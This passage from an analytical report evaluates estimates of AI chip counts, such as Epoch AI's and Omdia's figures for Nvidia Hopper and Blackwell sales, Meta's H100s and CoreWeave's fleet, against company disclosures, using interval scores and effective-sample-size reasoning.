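These formulas require an exact true value, and companies often don't give one. Suppose a company says it has 300,000 chips, rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, so the true number is between 250,000 and 350,000. An analyst had estimated 280,000, with an interval from 240,000 to 330,000. Depending on the true number, the log error is anywhere from −0.22 to +0.11. The estimate could be too high or too low, so it shouldn't count toward either side. The interval is probably a hit, but it would be a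 miss if the company had more than 330,000 chips. The interval's score is between 0.32 and 1.50, and both ends should be reported.

If the analyst has published a full probability distribution, or the simulation results behind the interval, a researcher can also use the logarithmic score. This is the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to what happened, in this case a number between 250,000 and 350,000. Scores closer to zero are better. The range should be only as wide as the company's rounding requires. The organizers of a flu forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also counted the probability just outside the range for several years, and Bracher and colleagues note that this made the score improper.

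One-sided disclosures, such as Amazon's "over 1.4 million" Trainium2s, can show only that an estimate was too low. An estimate of 1.2 million has a log error of −0.15 or lower, but the error of a higher estimate, such as 1.6 million, could have either sign. An interval from 0.9 million to 1.3 million is a definite miss, with a penalty of at least 1.48. An interval from 1.1 million to 1.8 million can't be a definite hit unless the researcher assumes, as Epoch AI did, that Amazon would have announced a higher number if it could.

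Without that assumption, a researcher who had only "over" disclosures and left out the unclear cases would find that every error was on the low side. Measured coverage would also be too low, because the researcher would be leaving out probable hits while still counting the misses. It is better to keep the unclear cases and give coverage as a range. For example, seven hits, two misses and one unclear case give a coverage of 70 to 80 percent.

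The logarithmic score doesn't solve this problem. If 84 percent of an analyst's simulated totals are above 1.4 million, the score is the logarithm of 0.84, or −0.17. An analyst who was sure that the company had 10 million chips would get zero, the best possible score.

### What a few checks can show

Companies disclose so few usable counts that a researcher may have only five or six checks. If an analyst is perfectly calibrated and the checks are independent, the chance that all of five 90 percent intervals contain the true value is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance of exactly one miss is 33 percent, and the chance of two or more is 8 percent.

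Compare an overconfident analyst whose "90 percent" intervals really contain the true value only 70 percent of the time.

| Result of five checks | Calibrated analyst (90%) | Overconfident analyst (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| No misses | 59% | 17% |
| One miss | 33% | 36% |
| Two or more misses | 8% | 47% |

The calibrated analyst is about three and a half times as likely as the overconfident one to get five hits, so five hits are mild evidence of good calibration. A single miss is almost no evidence either way, because both analysts would get that result about a third of the time. Two or more misses are a fairly strong sign of overconfidence, but even the overconfident analyst would have fewer than two misses more than half the time.

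An interval around the coverage itself also shows this. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) uses the same interval score to judge several methods of calculating one. With the traditional exact method, four hits in five give a 95 percent interval for the true coverage of 28 to 99 percent.

Twenty checks would be much better. If a researcher decided in advance to call an analyst overconfident after five or more misses in twenty, the calibrated analyst would get that label only 4 percent of the time and the overconfident one 76 percent of the time. It takes even more checks to show that intervals are too wide. A calibrated analyst has a 35 percent chance of ten hits in a row, and the chance of an unbroken run doesn't drop below 5 percent until the 29th straight hit.

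The direction of the errors can be informative sooner. If an analyst's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that six independent errors all go the same way is 2 in 64, or 3 percent (1 in 64 for each direction). This is a two-sided sign test, which counts both directions because the researcher would have been just as interested in either. With only five errors, the chance is 6 percent. Five or more errors out of six going the same way is unremarkable, since it happens 22 percent of the time by luck.

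### When checks share an error

All these probabilities assume that the checks are independent, but checks on chip estimates usually aren't, because several quarters often share a price error.

Suppose the error in the price has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.10 on the log scale. Everything else that goes wrong in a given quarter adds a separate error, also with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlation between the errors of any two quarters, written ρ (rho), is the shared variance divided by the total variance:

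*ρ = 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.5*

If every pair of errors has this correlation, the average of *n* errors is only as informative as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

*effective number of checks = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Six checks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7, independent checks. Adding more quarters hardly helps, because averaging cancels the separate errors but not the shared price error. Even a hundred checks would be equivalent to just under 2 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

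Medical researchers use the same formula when they recruit several patients from each doctor. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives the example of a trial with 128 patients, 32 from each of four doctors. A correlation of only 0.017 between patients of the same doctor made the 128 patients equivalent to 84 independent ones.

Shared errors also undermine the sign test. Each quarter's error is the price's shared contribution plus a separate error. All six errors will be positive only if the price's contribution, with its sign reversed, is smaller than every separate error. If these seven numbers all come from the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that all six errors are positive is 1 in 7, not 1 in 64. The chance that all six have the same sign is 2 in 7, or 29 percent, instead of 3 percent. Six errors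 on the same side would still show that this analyst's estimates had leaned that way, but they would be poor evidence that the analyst's next estimate, with a new price for a new chip, would too.

Correlated errors affect the coverage check less, because a miss can fall on either side of the interval, which makes hits and misses less correlated than the errors. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between hits is at most 0.25, and six checks of coverage are equivalent to at least 2.7 independent checks.

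The same formula applies when several analysts estimate the same number. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that correlation between sources can greatly reduce their combined value, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) says that another correlated expert usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) used American survey forecasts from 1968 to 2023 and found that averaging more than five to ten forecasters brought almost no further improvement. The squared error levelled off at about 80 percent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60 percent for inflation. Those figures imply correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6, so the average of even a large group was only about as accurate as that of 1.25 independent forecasters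 for growth and 1.7 for inflation.

For chip estimates, nobody knows the correlation, and six checks are too few to measure it, but a researcher can try several values. Six checks are equivalent to 3 independent checks if the correlation is 0.2, and to 1.2 if it is 0.8. Choosing checks that have less in common also helps. In the medical example, Killip and colleagues found that recruiting more doctors helped more than recruiting more patients per doctor. With a correlation of 0.5, six checks on a single price model are equivalent to 1.7 independent checks, while two checks on each of three unrelated models are equivalent to 4. A researcher could therefore learn more from one good count of Google's TPUs than from several more quarters of Nvidia's sales.

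## Nvidia's own totals

The largest chip counts available for checking estimates come from Nvidia. At a conference in Washington on October 28, 2025, Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwells and that Hopper had reached 4 million GPUs "in its entire life", according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). The Blackwell figure counts dies, so it is equivalent to 3 million packages. According to Epoch AI, Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion.

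Huang wasn't quite clear about which countries he meant to leave out. He first said that the Hopper figure excluded China and Asia and was "just the West", then that it excluded China. Epoch AI assumes that both totals leave out only China. If they also left out the rest of Asia, sales outside China were higher than 4 million and 3 million. Epoch's Hopper estimate would then be less of an overestimate than it looks, and its Blackwell estimate would be even further below the actual number.

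### Two errors that nearly cancel

The rows of Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to 4.31 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages through October 26, 2025, not counting the China-only models.

| | Epoch AI (millions) | Nvidia (millions) | Error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.31 | 4 | +8% | +0.07 |
| Blackwell packages | 2.54 | 3 | −15% | −0.17 |
| Both | 6.84 | 7 | −2% | −0.02 |
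| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 | 11.6 | −7% | −0.08 |

The grand total alone makes the model look almost perfect, because overestimating Hoppers by 310,000 partly offsets underestimating Blackwells by 460,000. The errors cancel less well in computing power, since each Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

The direction of Epoch's error is certain only for Blackwell. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, Nvidia had sold between 3.5 and 4.5 million Hoppers, and the log error of Epoch's 4.31 million estimate is between −0.04 and +0.21. If he rounded down, that estimate could be exactly right. For Blackwell, rounding to the nearest million would mean 5.5 to 6.5 million dies, or 2.75 to 3.25 million packages, all above Epoch's estimate of 2.54 million.

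### Did the intervals contain the totals?

The January table has a 90 percent interval for each chip in each quarter but none for the two totals. The totals' intervals depend on how the rows' errors are related. If the rows are all too high or too low together, each end of a total's interval is the sum of the corresponding ends in the rows. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the total's interval is narrower. The errors could also be partly related. Epoch AI sets one price range per year for Hopper and one for each Blackwell model, so rows with the same range probably share an error.

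| How the errors combine | Hopper interval (millions) | Blackwell interval (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All rows err together | 3.64–5.09 | 2.17–2.97 |
| Rows with the same price range err together | about 3.9–4.8 | about 2.3–2.9 |
| Every row errs separately | about 4.1–4.6 | about 2.4–2.7 |

Nvidia's total of 4 million Hoppers falls within the first two intervals and just outside the third. Hopper still counts as a hit because the third interval is hard to believe. An analyst who has the 2024 price wrong will have it wrong in all four quarters.

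The figure of 3 million Blackwells is outside all three intervals, though only 1 percent outside the first. If Nvidia shipped 5.9 million dies and Huang rounded up, the true number would be 2.95 million packages, which is inside the widest interval. But Epoch AI expects the head of a listed company to round down, so the intervals probably missed the true number.

These intervals are narrower than most of Epoch AI's. The top of the widest Blackwell interval is 1.37 times the bottom, compared with about twice for Epoch's typical interval. Epoch AI says it has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates, partly because Nvidia's disclosures corroborate them. On the interval score, where lower is better, the widest Blackwell interval gets 0.50 even though it misses 3 million. An interval spanning a factor of two would have contained that figure and scored 0.69. But if the errors in the rows were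 unrelated, the score would be about 2.2, so the case for narrow intervals depends on treating the price errors as shared.

### From $126 billion to 4 million Hoppers

Epoch AI tried to reconcile its Hopper model with Huang's figures. The model multiplies Nvidia's computing revenue in each quarter by Hopper's estimated share, which gives about $126 billion in total. Huang's two figures imply an average price of $25,000 per chip, and at that price the revenue would correspond to 5 million Hoppers. At $30,000, it would correspond to 4.2 million. Exactly 4 million would require an average price of $31,500, which is near the top of Epoch's range for 2024 ($25,000 to $32,000) and above its range for 2025 ($22,000 to $30,000).

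The model's estimate of Hopper revenue, $126 billion, is $26 billion higher than Huang's figure. Rounding could explain the whole difference if Nvidia rounded to the nearest hundred billion dollars. Otherwise, some of the $126 billion must have paid for something else.

Parts for complete servers might explain some of the gap. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. According to a 2023 article, servers that Nvidia packaged itself brought in 20 percent of its data center revenue. Together, these figures imply that the extra parts made up 5 to 6 percent of revenue, or about $7 billion of the $126 billion. Epoch AI's upper limit is 10 percent, or nearly $13 billion. But as Epoch points out, Nvidia may well have included these parts in its $100 billion, in which case they don't explain any of the gap.

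The L40 sales that the model counts as Hopper revenue are another possible explanation. Epoch finds it hard to believe that they came near $20 billion, and the analyst's forecast for 2023 was at most $3 billion. Software and cloud services are a third, but they brought in about $2 billion in 2024, and the model already subtracts 1 to 4 percent of computing revenue for them before calculating the number of chips.

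Even generous assumptions barely close the gap. Deducting 10 percent for server parts, 4 percent for software, and $3 billion of L40s in each of two years leaves $102 billion. Deducting $7 billion for server parts, $3 billion for L40s and $2.5 billion for software instead leaves $113.5 billion. Spread over 4 million chips, that is about $28,400 per chip, close to Epoch AI's central price of $28,200 for 2024.

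The $100 billion may also include networking equipment. In the same speech, Huang put Blackwell and early Rubin sales at $500 billion, and Wccftech reported that Nvidia later said this included networking. If the Hopper figure did too, the gap is much wider, because adding networking to Epoch AI's $126 billion would raise it to roughly $150 billion.

The $25,000 average is therefore less certain than it looks. If Nvidia rounded the revenue to the nearest ten billion dollars and the chips to the nearest million, the average price could be from $21,000 to $30,000. That range is hardly better than the press reports and analyst estimates that Epoch AI already had.

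### Why the Blackwell estimate was too low

Epoch AI suggests its model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. That would explain why its Hopper estimate is too high and its Blackwell estimate too low, but it can't explain the whole error. At Epoch's 2025 prices, the 310,000 Hoppers it overcounted are worth about $8 billion. That would have bought around 200,000 Blackwells, less than half of the 460,000 it undercounted.

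Such a large mistake also doesn't fit what Nvidia told investors. The model includes only 378,000 Hopper sales from April to October 2025, so removing 310,000 would leave 68,000. Yet Nvidia said Hopper sales rose in the quarter that ended in July. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's comments on the split between chip generations as fairly specific.

Overestimated prices could explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's counts and central prices imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, at an average of $39,400 per package. With the same revenue, 3 million packages would have averaged $33,400 each, which is at the bottom of Epoch's price range for the B200 and below its range for the B300.

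At least one of Epoch AI's sources, HSBC, had prices that low. It estimated that a module with two Blackwell packages sold for $60,000 to $70,000, or about $32,500 per package, and its prices for full racks imply that the B300 cost 15 percent more. With these prices, the model gives about 2.9 million packages. Epoch AI gave more weight to higher estimates of rack prices, including those from SemiAnalysis. Standalone B200s and the weaker B100 are cheaper than the rack versions that the model assumes, so a larger share of them would also have raised the count.

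Huang's forecast implies a higher price. He expected Nvidia to ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs for $500 billion through 2026, which is 10 million packages at $50,000 each. Subtracting 18 percent for networking, based on networking's share of data center revenue in one recent quarter, leaves about $41,000 per package. But most of those chips would be later, more expensive models, so the first 3 million could still have averaged $33,400.

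Timing could also matter, though Epoch AI doesn't discuss it. At the October 2025 pace in its table, 460,000 packages are about six weeks of sales. If Huang's 6 million included chips that had left the factory but Nvidia hadn't yet booked as revenue, both counts could be right. But he said "shipped", and nothing in the speech suggests he meant anything earlier than delivery.

Nvidia clarified that 30 percent of the projected demand had already shipped. That figure is probably 6 million GPUs divided by 20 million, in which case it adds no information about prices. Wccftech takes it to mean $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, but 30 percent of $500 billion is $150 billion. That is more than Nvidia's entire data center revenue from February to October 2025 plus the $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the quarter before.

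### A match made with the answer in hand

Epoch AI released its database more than two months after Huang's speech, so the researchers already knew Nvidia's totals. Three weeks after the release, they found that a bug had made their code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended, which made the chip counts too low. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper total above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had started. In the notes to its price table, Epoch AI explains the higher 2024 and 2025 prices by citing possible server revenue and the "CEO's volume disclosure".

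It was reasonable to argue for higher prices, since the H200 costs more than the H100. Without the disclosure, though, the available price reports led to quite different estimates. SemiAnalysis listed an average price of $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200 in 2024. Using that price for 2024 and 2025 would have given about 4.8 million Hoppers, 20 percent too many. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. The middle of that range would have given about 3.8 million, 6 percent too few.

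The Blackwell error is more informative because Epoch AI left it in place. Epoch AI wrote that the conclusions were "not far off" and that it wouldn't try to resolve the difference fully. But the researchers knew Nvidia's total, and they would probably have looked harder for a mistake if the gap had been 40 percent instead of 15. An estimate made without knowing the total might have been further off.

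### Omdia's customers and the 1.3 million

In December 2024, before Nvidia disclosed its own totals, Omdia estimated how many Hoppers the biggest customers had bought that year. The figures were 485,000 for Microsoft, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google (Data Center Dynamics, 2024), and 125,000 for Oracle (reported by Epoch AI). The four add up to 975,000.

Nvidia's slide from March 2025 put the same four companies' purchases at 1.3 million. Omdia's total was 25 percent lower, a log error of −0.29. Because the 1.3 million is rounded, the shortfall could be anywhere from 22 to 28 percent. Omdia gave no range to check.

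Omdia may not have counted the whole year. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reported Omdia's estimates on December 19, before the fourth quarter ended. In Epoch AI's table, the first three quarters account for 74.5 percent of the Hoppers Nvidia sold in 2024. If the 975,000 covered only those quarters and the four companies' share of sales stayed the same in the fourth, their total for the year would be 1.31 million, almost exactly Nvidia's figure.

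This is plausible because Omdia's method relies partly on buyers' capital spending, and by mid-December companies such as Google had published spending figures only through the end of September. But Omdia could have projected the fourth quarter, and both Confino and Data Center Dynamics present Omdia's numbers as purchases for the year.

Smaller timing differences don't fully explain the gap. A count that stopped in mid-December would include about 96 percent of the year's Hoppers. Omdia might also have counted each chip about three months late, when the finished server shipped. Its 2024 count would then cover chips sold from October 2023 to September 2024, when sales were 90 percent of the calendar year's. Correcting for that raises Omdia's 975,000 to 1.08 million, still 17 percent below Nvidia's number.

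Nvidia's statements about revenue also suggest that 975,000 is too low for a full year. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia told investors cloud providers brought in about 45 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in July 2024 and about 50 percent in the quarter ending in January 2025. Large customers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips should be at least as high as their share of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.67 million Hoppers outside China in 2024. 975,000 would be only 36 percent of that total, while 1.3 million would be 49 percent.

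Nvidia's Hopper figure is also somewhat uncertain. The Blackwell figure on the same slide turned out to be orders, so the Hopper figure could include chips that the companies ordered in 2024 and received in 2025. This seems less likely for a year that had already ended, but Nvidia didn't say whether the figure counted orders or shipments.

The pair's log error is therefore −0.29 if Omdia meant the full year and about zero if it meant the first nine months. The close fit isn't a reason to choose the nine-month reading. Omdia's original report would presumably show which period the estimate covers.

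The table may still be a good guide to who bought more. Omdia's figures put Amazon's purchases at 40 percent of Microsoft's and Google's at 35 percent. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025, and Amazon's and Google's shares were 39 and 29 percent relative to Microsoft's. Epoch AI uses Omdia's numbers as relative shares, which it scales up to match Nvidia's revenue.

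### Forecasts of Nvidia's output

Forecasters could not have used the October 2025 totals, so the totals are an independent check on their forecasts. A public forecast from November 2024 put Nvidia's 2025 sales at 2 million Hoppers and 5 million Blackwells. The split was based on the different packaging processes TSMC uses for the two generations and on how quickly Blackwell production was likely to grow.

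Nvidia has not given a Blackwell count for calendar 2025, but we can estimate one roughly. Subtracting the 200,000 packages that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 from Huang's 3 million leaves 2.8 million by late October. At October's pace, another 700,000 would have followed by the end of December, for a total of 3.5 million. By that estimate, the forecast of 5 million was about 40 percent too high, a log error of +0.36. Comparing it with the 7 million dies in those packages would wrongly make it look 29 percent too low.

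The forecast overestimated the number of chips but underestimated revenue, so the error didn't come from expecting too much demand. It used a projection of $173 billion for Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at around $200 billion. The forecast works out to only $25,000 of revenue per chip, and Blackwells cost far more than that. Its figure of 2 million Hoppers was also much too high, since Epoch's table has 710,000 by late October, or 1.24 million including H20s.

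Delays may have contributed. In December 2024 the research firm TrendForce reported limited Blackwell shipments that quarter and expected shipments of the main Blackwell racks to peak between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Forecasts for 2024 seem to have been too low instead, though they may have been right for the H100 alone. Press estimates from 2023 put H100 output in 2024 at 1.5 to 2 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, which includes the H200, is 2.67 million. Nvidia's figure of 1.3 million for four customers also includes the H200, and it points to a total well above 2 million. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from the middle of 2024. If it did, Nvidia sold no more than about 1.9 million H100s that year, which would be consistent with the press estimates.

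### The H20 in China

Huang's totals leave out China, so they can't be used to check estimates of H20 sales. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's table has 963,000, with a range from 740,000 to 1.25 million if the four quarterly estimates are all too high or all too low. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch relied partly on Reuters for its H20 prices.

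Nvidia reports its revenue from China but not how many chips it sells there. China accounted for about 13 percent of revenue in 2024. Epoch AI's figures imply total revenue of $131 billion for the fiscal year, so revenue from China was about $17 billion. A million H20s at $12,000 to $15,000 each would have brought in $12 billion to $15 billion of that. The rest would have come from gaming cards, networking equipment and other products.

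The estimate passes this check, but the check rules out only estimates above 1.4 million H20s, the number that $17 billion would buy at $12,000 each. An estimate as low as 600,000 would also pass, because nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of the $17 billion came from other products.

A later disclosure slightly supports Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia said it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, just before the export ban took full effect. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2024 implies about $4 billion, which is reasonably close. If Nvidia had sold only 600,000 H20s in all of 2024, it would have averaged about $1.8 billion a quarter that year, and sales would have had to rise very steeply to reach $4.6 billion. Such a rise is possible, though, because Chinese companies may have been stocking up before the ban.

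Omdia's customer table also includes H20s under the name Hopper. It lists about 230,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, which Confino ranks as Nvidia's largest customers after Microsoft. Their combined 460,000 would be a little under half of the million that Reuters reported, which is believable for two of China's biggest technology companies. But if all of these chips were H20s, each company bought the computing power of only about 35,000 H100s, far less than Oracle's 125,000 Hoppers.

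### Dollars instead of chips in 2026

Nvidia's prominent sales figures in 2026 have been in dollars. At the company's March conference, Huang said he now saw at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026). Nellis and Cherney (2026) reported that this figure covers Blackwell and Rubin chips but not networking or the new processors that use technology from the chip company Groq. The $500 billion figure from October included networking and ran only through 2026, so subtracting it from the $1 trillion doesn't give the expected sales for 2027.

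NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of Huang's March keynote includes a count of "hundreds of millions" of GPUs and computing systems that run CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. That count includes gaming cards going back many years, so it can't be used to check data center sales. Huang's October forecast of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs is more promising. If Nvidia reports how many of them it had shipped by the end of 2026, researchers could halve that number and compare it with estimates that Epoch AI and others have already published.

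## Counts from large buyers: Meta, CoreWeave and xAI

Nvidia's totals can show whether an analyst's chip count was right, but not whether the analyst assigned the chips to the right companies. Checking the second requires figures from the buyers, and most buyers publish none. Meta announced how many H100s it expected to have at the end of 2024. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, counted its GPUs in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Elon Musk's xAI has given figures for its Colossus data centers, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, described the data centers in its own prospectus.

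### Meta's 350,000 H100s

Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* (2024). By Omdia's estimates, only Microsoft bought a similar number, while Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent bought around 50,000 each. Omdia estimated that Meta bought another 224,000 Hoppers in 2024, for a two-year total of about 374,000.

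In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Instagram that the company's plans included "350,000 H100s by the end of this year". Meta's other GPUs would bring the total to almost 600,000 H100-equivalents. Some people have read the 350,000 as the number of H100s Meta would own at the end of the year, and others as the number it would buy during the year. ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters used to train its Llama 3* reported that Meta would acquire 350,000 H100s to expand its portfolio. Epoch AI writes that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024.

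Whether Omdia was too high or too low depends on this choice. Its two-year total is 7 percent too high (a log error of +0.07) when compared with a stock of 350,000, but its 2024 estimate of 224,000 is 34 percent too low (a log error of −0.42) when compared with purchases of 340,000 that year.

Meta's wording suggests that 350,000 was the total number of H100s it expected to have at the end of the year, rather than the number it would acquire that year. On an earnings call in February, Meta (2024) said that by the end of the year "we'll have about 350k H100s". In an engineering post in March, Meta (2024) said it was aiming for an infrastructure that "will include" 350,000 of them.

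The arithmetic also supports the stock interpretation. To own 350,000 H100s after buying 340,000 in one year, Meta would have needed to start the year with only 10,000. Omdia's estimate for 2023 was 150,000. By March 2024, Meta also had two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and was already training Llama 3 on one of them.

Meta's "about 350,000" is a round number, though. If Meta rounded to the nearest 50,000, it planned to have between 325,000 and 375,000, and Omdia's total could be anywhere from almost exactly right to 15 percent too high.

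### A good total from two doubtful years

The 7 percent error depends on Omdia's 2024 figure covering the whole year. If Omdia counted only through September, its total for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle would almost exactly match Nvidia's figure of 1.3 million. Scaling up Meta's 224,000 in the same way gives about 301,000 for the year and a two-year total of 451,000.

| | Omdia counted all of 2024 | Omdia counted January to September |
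|---|---|---|
| Meta would own 350,000 | +7% (log error +0.07) | +29% (+0.25) |
| Meta would buy 340,000 | −34% (−0.42) | −12% (−0.12) |

Under the nine-month reading, Omdia's estimates are therefore right for the four cloud companies but far off for Meta. All five estimates can be right only if Meta ended the year with far more H100s than it had planned.

Epoch AI attributes about 11 percent of Nvidia's 2024 data center revenue to Meta and, with less confidence, applies the same share to 2023. It also assumes that the largest customers get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average customer. Applied to Epoch's sales table, these assumptions imply that Meta bought about 100,000 H100s in 2023 and 305,000 Hoppers in 2024, or 405,000 in all.

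For 2023, Omdia's estimate is about 50 percent higher than that, and for 2024 it is 27 percent lower, but the two-year totals differ by only 8 percent. Omdia's small error against Meta's plan may therefore be the result of two larger errors that offset each other. Epoch AI's shares can't confirm or rule this out, because Epoch derived them partly from Omdia's 2024 table.

Installation time could also change the sign of the error. Meta said it would "have" the chips, which could mean having them running. About a quarter of the Hoppers sold in 2024 were sold in the last three months of the year. If Meta needed three months to install its share of those, only about 317,000 of the 374,000 chips Omdia estimated would have been running by the end of December, 9 percent fewer than Meta planned.

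### Whether Meta reached its target

All of these errors are differences between Omdia's estimates and Meta's plan, and Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it had met or exceeded that plan. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on large computing systems, lists 350,000 H100s and 600,000 H100-equivalents as Meta's holdings "as of November 2024". Meta had announced the same numbers for the end of December, so the entry may just repeat the plan.

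In August 2025, Wes Bland, a research scientist at Meta, told a networking conference that the company's GPU fleet exceeded 600,000 H100-equivalents, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Interconnects* (2025). Meta had therefore reached the larger target by then, but he spoke eight months after the deadline, so his statement doesn't establish whether Meta reached it on time. The figure also doesn't separate H100s from other chips.

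The number is also surprisingly low for August 2025. Epoch AI's table lists about 521,000 Blackwell packages sold in the first quarter of that year, and Epoch attributes about 13 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Meta. At that share, Meta would have bought about 68,000 packages that quarter, or 170,000 H100-equivalents. If Meta had 600,000 in December, it should have had well over 750,000 by August. Meta may have missed its target, or Bland may have used an old round number that was still correct as a minimum.

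Meta may also have changed its mix of chips. In January 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Tom's Hardware that demand for Hopper would fall later in the year as the largest buyers looked to Blackwell. Blackwell then arrived late, and Epoch AI suggests Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells than it had expected. In that case, Omdia's estimate could be too low even though it is higher than Meta's plan. Without a count of the H100s Meta actually had, comparing the estimate with the plan can't show how accurate Omdia was.

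### The other 250,000

Subtracting 350,000 from 600,000 leaves 250,000 H100-equivalents of other GPUs. Both numbers are rounded, and Zuckerberg said "almost" 600,000, so the remainder could be between about 200,000 and 275,000. The remainder can't be used to test Omdia's Hopper estimates, but it raises the question of whether Meta could have planned to get that much computing power from other chips.

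Older Nvidia chips could supply only a small part of the 250,000 H100 equivalents. A research cluster that Meta described in 2022 had 16,000 A100s, equal to about 5,000 H100s. Reaching the full amount with A100s alone would take roughly 780,000 of them, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only 193,000 in 2023, not counting the Chinese version.

Tom's Hardware expected Blackwells and AMD's MI300 chips to fill the gap. According to Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold only 201,000 Blackwell packages to all customers by the end of 2024. If Meta bought 11 percent of them, it would have had about 22,000 packages, or 55,000 H100-equivalents, and few of them could have been running by then.

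AMD chips would therefore have to make up most of the remainder. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of all MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30 percent. Epoch AI treats these shares as high-end figures, because it would be unusual for two customers to buy 80 percent of a chip's sales. Epoch's table lists about 80,000 AMD chips sold in the second quarter of 2024. If Meta bought half that number every quarter, it would have 160,000 after a year. If each AMD chip counted as one H100, Meta's AMD chips, Blackwells and old A100s would add up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

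The target was therefore plausible only with a generous estimate of Meta's AMD purchases. Meta also hasn't explained how it converts other GPUs into H100-equivalents. Lockwood points out that Meta rated its two H100 clusters at 200 exaflops (quintillions of operations per second), which assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles a chip's rated speed. Without the shortcut, Lockwood calculates 97 exaflops. If Meta applied the shortcut to only some chips, its H100-equivalent would be quite a different unit from Epoch's.

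### CoreWeave's GPU counts

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out Nvidia chips. Unlike Meta's plan, its March 2025 prospectus is a regulatory filing and counts chips the company already had. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later.

Epoch AI's estimates of CoreWeave's fleet for those years start from these counts, so the counts can't be used to test the estimates. But CoreWeave also gave its electrical power for the same dates, and comparing the two series tests how well power predicts the number of chips. Epoch AI's model of data centers assumes that an H100 needs 1,275 watts including its share of the server, plus 14 percent for other computing equipment, or 1,454 watts in total. The table shows how many chips an outsider would have estimated from CoreWeave's power alone by assuming that every chip was an H100.

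| End of | Power | GPUs estimated from power | GPUs disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW | 6,900 | 17,000 | −60% |
| 2023 | 70 MW | 48,100 | 53,000 | −9% |
| 2024 | 360 MW | 247,600 | 250,000 | −1% |

By the end of 2024, nearly all of CoreWeave's chips were H100s or H200s, which draw the same power, so the estimate based on power is almost exact. Two years earlier, CoreWeave had a mix of older chips and graphics cards that each used less than half as much power, so the same method misses most of them. Estimating a site's chip count from its power therefore requires knowing which chips are there.

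Epoch AI made the comparison after the prospectus came out, as a check on its own assumptions, so the 1 percent error does not come from a blind test. It had to assume that CoreWeave's "active power" covers computing equipment but not cooling. The close match supports that assumption, since including cooling would have raised the power per chip well above 1,454 watts.

### A very narrow interval for 2025

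CoreWeave's regular updates for 2025 gave power but not GPU counts. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, puts active power at over 850 megawatts at the end of the year, up from about 360. CoreWeave added about 260 megawatts, over half of the increase, in the last quarter.

Epoch AI converted this power into a chip count. It assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of Hoppers and Blackwells as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that it installed them after a delay that shrank from three months to about five weeks over the year. Epoch AI estimated 497,000 GPUs, equivalent to 781,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 758,000 to 805,000 H100 equivalents.

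The top of that interval is only 6 percent above the bottom, compared with 37 percent for the widest Blackwell interval, which still missed Nvidia's total. Some of the precision is justified, because CoreWeave reported the power figures and the starting count of 250,000 GPUs. The uncertainty is in the 490 megawatts it added during 2025.

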